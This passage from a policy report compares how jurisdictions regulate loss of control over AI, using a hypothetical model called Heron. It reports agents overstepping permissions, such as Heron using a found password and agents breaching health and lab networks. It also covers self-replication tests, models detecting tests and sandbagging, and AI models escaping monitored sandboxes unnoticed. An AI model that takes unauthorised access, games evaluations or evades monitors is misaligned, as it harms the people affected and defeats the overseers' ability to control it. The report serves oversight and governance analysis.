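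Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether South Korea requires developers to evaluate their models. In their abstract, they identify only the EU as having a binding requirement, but in their detailed findings they also count Article 30 of the Korean Act. In either case, they found no instrument outside the EU that connects an assessment to enforceable follow-up.

The Act doesn't create a channel for reporting serious incidents either. The closest equivalent is in the financial sector, where voluntary guidelines say companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider system has happened or may happen. This is broader than most reporting rules because it includes incidents that haven't happened yet. If a bank found its agent trying passwords on another bank's network, it should report the attempt even if every password had failed. A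 developer that saw the same behaviour in its own laboratory would have no equivalent channel. A draft notice for operators above the compute threshold was out for consultation in the summer and may fill part of this gap.

### Four ways to write the same risk

Governments that directly address loss of control describe it in very different ways. Schwab and colleagues compare four texts, from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the Australian state of New South Wales, India and the EU.

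| Text | What it asks for | Legal weight | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE ethics principles | AI must not hurt or deceive people autonomously | Advisory | Mostly once the behaviour has occurred |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework, 2026 | Limits on self-replication, and switches that stop a system in real time | Mandatory for state agencies | When an agency assesses a system |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Human approval for critical actions | Guidance | Just before the system acts |
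| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty | During development and before release |

The Emirati wording is the most categorical and the hardest to apply. It covers both an AI system that bluffs in a card game and one that hides a second copy of itself from its owner, since both deceive people, and it gives an investigator little help in telling them apart. It does not cover an agent that quietly collects passwords without hurting or lying to anyone.

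New South Wales has the most practical text for replication. Its framework includes questions on whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion with other systems or self-preservation. An official buying an agent to process building permits could ask the supplier to demonstrate the off switch and show that the agent can't install software on other machines. Only four provisions in the survey call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, three in this framework and one in the Indian guidelines. The New South Wales framework binds state agencies but not private companies.

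India's rule is useful against a deployed agent that seeks too much access. If an agent at a port has to ask before it opens a new account or changes a safety setting, it can't extend its powers unnoticed. The rule depends on someone deciding which actions are critical, and on people reading what they approve. A manager who receives 300 requests a day will probably start approving them all without reading them. The rule also gives little protection against an agent that has found a way around the approval system, as several did in the summer of 2026.

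The EU's version takes effect earliest, because it can keep a dangerous model from reaching customers, but it also relies most on the developer.

No two of these texts share a threshold or a trigger, so the same product could satisfy one and fail another. These differences make a treaty harder to write, but they are less of a problem for a government that wants to protect itself, because the rules apply at different moments and could work together. A government could refuse models whose developers have not completed an EU-style assessment, test a product's off switch before buying it, and require approval for critical actions once the product is in use.

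### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The comparison of these four texts comes from the most detailed survey of such rules so far. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and other jurisdictions, plus the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They chose places that carry weight in AI policy but have no frontier developer, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. Their method was roughly as follows:

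1. **Select the documents.** They kept texts that define general-purpose AI or respond to its particular risks, which left 101.
2. **Extract the provisions.** They looked for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents.
3. **Record what is missing.** If a complete search of a jurisdiction found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding.
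4. **Check the results.** Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. An AI model helped to extract most of the provisions, and a researcher compared each one with the original text.

Of the 382 provisions identified, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The number of provisions a country has is a poor guide to their legal force. Japan has 25, none of them in binding law, while Peru has little besides a binding criminal statute.

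Of the survey's 127 bans, 90 target uses of AI and 24 target capabilities. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Ten of the 24 capability bans are in documents from the UAE, six are Australian and three are Indian, so most of them come from a few ethics charters and guidelines.

None of the 127 prohibits offensive cyber capability, and only one concerns CBRN weapons. Governments have noticed the cyber risk, which 21 provisions on risk assessment mention. They may have seen no need for a separate ban because hacking is already a crime in most countries. However, such laws are hard to apply to an AI agent that nobody told to attack.

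None of the prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so even the good ones are difficult to enforce before a model is released. If a model copied itself in 3 of 100 attempts, for example, two officials could reasonably disagree about whether it had broken a limit on self-replication. In addition, 56 per cent of the prohibitions include no way to detect a breach. The share is highest among the strictest prohibitions, the absolute bans, at 27 of 39.

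The survey excludes defence and national security, where many governments would put rules on cyber weapons and where documents are often secret, so "none on offensive cyber capability" describes only public civilian rules. The survey generally counts each section of a document as one provision, so a law with ten bans in a single section can count once while a wordy guideline counts ten times. Its four areas are based partly on the EU's AI Act, which favours the EU when the survey measures how complete each system is. The study is still a working paper, and the twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample, so its percentages describe this group rather than the world.

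### A second survey, of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades how well prepared 24 countries are for risks from frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Its two top grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Three researchers led the work, one from the University of Cambridge and two from Chinese institutions.

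| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries with one of the top two grades |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Red-teaming and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Managing agents' permissions and tracing their actions | About a third |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks and permissions, and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

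The results look better for legislation than those of Schwab and colleagues, mostly because the indicator combines laws with policies and ethical rules, so a country with a good strategy and no statute could score well. The two surveys agree on incident reporting. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and only about six of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for it. The agreement is fairly convincing because the teams used different methods, although some countries may be in both samples.

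The conference's classification also separates the three dangerous categories. It puts cyberattack under misuse and crime, where the report finds strong evidence of real harm. It puts self-replication and loss of control under "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", where the evidence is mainly from tests and expert judgement. For these, the report recommends testing before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take control of a system or shut it down. These recommendations are sensible, but the countries are weakest in this area, since only about five of them have stable controls on deployment.

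This survey excludes military uses, relies on published information, and is not meant as a ranking. The grades involve judgement, and only three of the countries have low or lower-middle incomes, too few to support conclusions about poorer countries in general.

### Should these countries regulate only deployment?

Anton Leicht, as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, argues that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people deploy AI. They can't license or tax a company in California, and an international agreement can't bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht adds that European technology rules used to spread abroad partly because few politicians paid attention to them, but that politicians now pay attention to rules on AI. On this view, trying to constrain frontier developers from outside uses up political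 effort and achieves little.

Most of these countries already do roughly what Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues found that the countries' rules mainly concern buyers, platforms, banks and public offices. This can work well because companies take seriously a regulator that already supervises them. For example, the UAE central bank's guidance on AI is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Japan's government procurement rules require tests before a system is used and again after a major model update.

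Deployment rules are also well suited to limiting power seeking by AI agents in ordinary workplaces. A company can remove many of an agent's opportunities to gain power by giving it a spending limit, a short list of permissions and a working off switch, regardless of how the developer trained it. These rules matter even more for open-weight models, because once a model is public, regulators can influence only the people who run it.

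The argument is weakest for attacks from abroad. Woollacott's October article mentions that OpenAI's agents breached Medicare, Australia's health system. The Australian prime minister complained that the company took "way too long" to reveal the breach. If those agents were running in an American laboratory, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, no Australian had deployed them, and a rule on deployment in Australia would not have applied. The same is true of a copy that installs itself on a server in a country where the original was never on sale.

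Good deployment rules also depend on information that only developers have. A hospital deciding whether to give an agent access to its network would like to know how often the model ignored its permissions in testing. If the developer doesn't have to run that test or share the result, the hospital and its regulator have to guess.

Leicht is probably right that Kenya or Switzerland can't stop an American company from training a dangerous model, but that isn't a reason to ignore developers altogether. These countries could make test results and timely incident reports a condition of selling to government, which would require a company to provide evidence rather than change its model. They could also pass on reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which has powers over developers that these countries lack.

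## One hypothetical model assessed under six sets of rules

The differences between these rules are easier to see when all of them apply to the same model. This section uses Heron, an invented general-purpose model with an invented developer and invented test results.

The developer is a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue. It used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Heron, which is close to the best models on the market. It plans to keep the weights private and sell access in the United States, China, the EU, South Korea and Britain. Its tests produced three worrying results:

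- **Replication:** Heron completes 14 of 20 component tasks, such as renting a server or installing a copy of itself there.
- **Cyberattack:** with its safeguards off, Heron finishes a long attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.
- **Power seeking:** while fixing a routine bug inside the company, Heron found an engineer's password and used it to open a database it had no permission to read. Nobody came to any harm.

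### What triggers a duty

Heron's training compute has more legal effect than any of its test results. If training takes 90 days at a constant rate, Heron passes the EU's threshold on day 3 and the Californian and Korean threshold on day 30, long before anyone can test the finished model. California's heaviest duties also depend on revenue, and the company's revenue is four times the amount that triggers them. South Korea's duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and its risks are severe, so whether they apply to Heron depends heavily on who makes those judgements.

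| Rules | What triggers a duty | What the developer must do | Who checks | Can anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework and draft grading standard | Use in a product, graded by setting, intelligence and scale | Nothing binding; grade each product and match precautions to the grade | The company, outside testers and regulators | Not under these texts, though some public services need a security assessment under other rules |
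| US Executive Order 14409 | Tested hacking ability above a secret threshold | Nothing compulsory; may give access for up to 30 days | The NSA and other agencies | Not under the order, though export controls might do it |
| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue; for most incident reports, harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the model, assess internal use | Attorney general; emergency services office receives reports | No, but breaches can bring fines |
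| EU AI Act and Code | Compute, or designation based on capability or reach | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | AI Office | Yes, but release needs no advance approval |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Compute, state of the art and severe risk | Assess and manage risks | Mainly the developer | Schwab and colleagues found no enforceable follow-up to an assessment |
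| UK voluntary testing | The developer's consent | Nothing | AISI | No |

Heron's hacking result matters most under the US executive order, but its developer can't know in advance whether 3 successes in 10 are enough to make Heron a "covered frontier model", because the order's threshold is secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this threshold with the EU's public criteria. The developer may learn the outcome afterwards, because the White House's text of the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

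In Britain, testing needs the developer's consent and also depends on when the model arrives. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident and could resume most of its testing only at the start of October. If Heron had arrived in September, the developer could have released it without waiting for a British result on hacking.

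Heron's theft of the password has little legal effect, although it is the only evidence of what Heron does without being asked. It closely matches behaviour that TC260 lists as a present fault of models, but TC260's framework is only guidance. In California the developer doesn't have to report the theft, because it caused no injury and Heron deceived nobody. A developer that follows the EU's Code should consider the theft when assessing the risk of loss of control, and might mention it in the report it sends to the AI Office before release. Elsewhere, the company could fix the permission and tell nobody, probably without breaking any rule in the table.

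The power to stop a release also lies mainly with the EU, which can restrict or recall Heron. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its turnover, or $60 million, which is sixty times California's maximum for a single violation. But the AI Office would have to find a problem first. If the developer judged the risk acceptable and submitted its report, it could start selling Heron the next day.

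### Changing one fact at a time

Now suppose that one fact about Heron is different and everything else stays the same.

| Rules | 7 replication tasks completed, not 14 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, same abilities | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Perhaps a lower rating for intelligence | No change | Each company that builds on a copy grades its own product |
| US order | No change | No change | Outside the framework, as reported |
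| California | Matters only if the developer's own framework sets a limit | Heron is no longer a frontier model | Same duties |
| EU | Perhaps a lower tier in the developer's own framework | Still above the threshold | Same basic duties, but a recall cannot reach every copy |
| South Korea | Probably no change | Outside the class | No change in class |
| UK | AISI reports a lower score | No change | AISI no longer needs consent |

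Neither halving Heron's replication score nor raising it to 20 out of 20 tasks would change its legal class under any of the six sets of rules. The score would matter only for limits that the developer sets for itself under the EU's Code or California's statute.

Cutting the compute has the largest effect, even though Heron is as dangerous as before. It would no longer fall under California's duties for frontier models or South Korea's strictest category. The EU would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities, because the EU's threshold is a tenth of theirs. Heron's treatment under the American order and at AISI would not change, because it depends on what a model can do.

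Publishing the weights makes Heron harder to control and also takes it out of the American review, unless officials extend the framework to open models. AISI could test Heron without asking permission, but by then the weights would already be public. An EU order to withdraw the model would still bind the company, but not a criminal who had already downloaded it.

### There is no agreed pass mark for replication

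A regulator can't tell from a score of 14 out of 20 how likely Heron is to copy itself from start to finish. Suppose the tasks cover four stages, with five tasks each: obtaining the weights, paying for a computer, installing the copy and keeping it running. The regulator could then roughly estimate the likelihood by treating the share of tasks Heron completes at each stage as its chance of getting through that stage, and multiplying the four chances.

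| Tasks completed at each stage | Total score | Chance of completing all four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3, 3 | 14 | 23% |
| 5, 5, 3, 1 | 14 | 12% |
| 5, 5, 4, 0 | 14 | 0% |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 7 | 1% |

The same total can therefore mean a serious risk or almost none. The risk also rises with the number of attempts. If each model could try ten times and nobody interfered, the one in the first row would have about a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and even the one in the last row would have about a 12 per cent chance. Real stages aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a pass mark needs a minimum for each stage and a stated number of attempts.

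For now, developers choose their own limits, often in terms that nobody can measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best company scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe". The study measures what companies wrote rather than what they do, and AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety, so low scores were to be expected. Vague wording is still a problem for California, whose law enforces a company's own framework, and the paper found it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

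A numerical limit can be just as unhelpful if it is based on the wrong measure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one company's numerical limit for loss of control, which requires the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Heron could easily meet this limit and still copy itself to another machine.

More recent frameworks follow the law more closely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence and loss of control, as the EU's Code requires, and a procedure for what California calls "critical safety incidents". A shared format helps regulators compare companies, but they still need to agree on where the tiers should begin.

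The most informative test would have Heron attempt the whole sequence on a closed network with a mock cloud provider and mock payment checks. A regulator could set the pass mark as a number of successes in, say, 50 full attempts. Such a test is expensive to build, and making it realistic can also be dangerous, as AISI found when it gave its agents internet access. A closed network avoids this danger but may leave out the obstacles that would stop a copy in real life, such as a suspicious bank.

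### Nobody has an accepted test for power seeking

The missing information about Heron's password theft is how many chances Heron had to do something similar. One unauthorised act in 50 tasks would be alarming, while one in 50,000 might reflect an odd set of instructions. But few tasks leave a password within reach, so counting every task would understate the problem. The fairest figure would count only the tasks that offered such an opportunity and give the share in which Heron took it.

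Ruling out rare behaviour takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that Heron oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs with no violations. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be high for a popular product, because if customers gave Heron a million such tasks a day, it would take forbidden access about a thousand times daily.

Results from one setting are also a poor guide to another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5, all of which occurred in hacking exercises. An AI office assistant that books meetings might overstep far less often, or in ways that hacking exercises would not reveal.

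Questioning a model cannot replace observing its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated AISI's incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems. Heron might likewise answer a question about respecting permissions perfectly and then use the next password it found.

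A shared test could consist of several hundred ordinary jobs, such as repairing a website or sorting invoices. Each job would come with a written list of permissions, and the model would be able to reach some access that was useful but forbidden. Evaluators would record how often the model used that access and how far it went. They would have to keep changing the jobs, because a developer could train Heron on a fixed set until its score looked good. The test would measure unauthorised access fairly well, but not influence that an agent gained with its managers' approval.

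### Models that suspect a test

These results are all harder to interpret if Heron can tell that it is being tested. 凤凰网, citing UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

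A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 faked its results in nearly every run. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, counting a test only if internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share by that measure as 43 per cent, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

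The test would make Heron look safer than it is if Heron left a password alone because it thought evaluators were watching. The test could make Heron look more dangerous than it is if Heron took the password because it thought the whole company was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

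They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, since an agent that wrongly decides its victims are fictional can do real damage. The rule would stop Heron's developer from dismissing the password incident as play-acting. But it only helps with bad results. If Heron behaves perfectly in a test it has recognised, the evaluator still doesn't know how it would behave elsewhere.

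To check whether Heron behaves differently when it detects a test, evaluators could compare its results on several versions of the same task, from an obvious exercise to a close copy of real work. If Heron took the password in 1 per cent of obvious tests and 8 per cent of realistic ones, regulators would know that ordinary test scores understated the risk. Equal rates would be reassuring only if Heron had not detected that the realistic version was a test. Making tests realistic enough will probably get harder as models get better at detecting them.

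Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly. This matters under the American order, where a low hacking score would keep Heron out of the review. Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving the model more help and more attempts, or by training it on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumps. None of these methods proves that the score reflects the model's full ability.

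Another option is to rely less on tests and watch models in real use, often with a second AI system checking what the first one does. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down.

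AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, even with its safeguards off. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

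AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. Heron's developer could therefore expect monitoring to work better against replication than against power seeking. Copying the model's weights to an outside machine requires moving a very large file, which a network alert can catch. Power seeking can be harder to detect, because an action such as opening one extra database with a valid password looks much like ordinary work.
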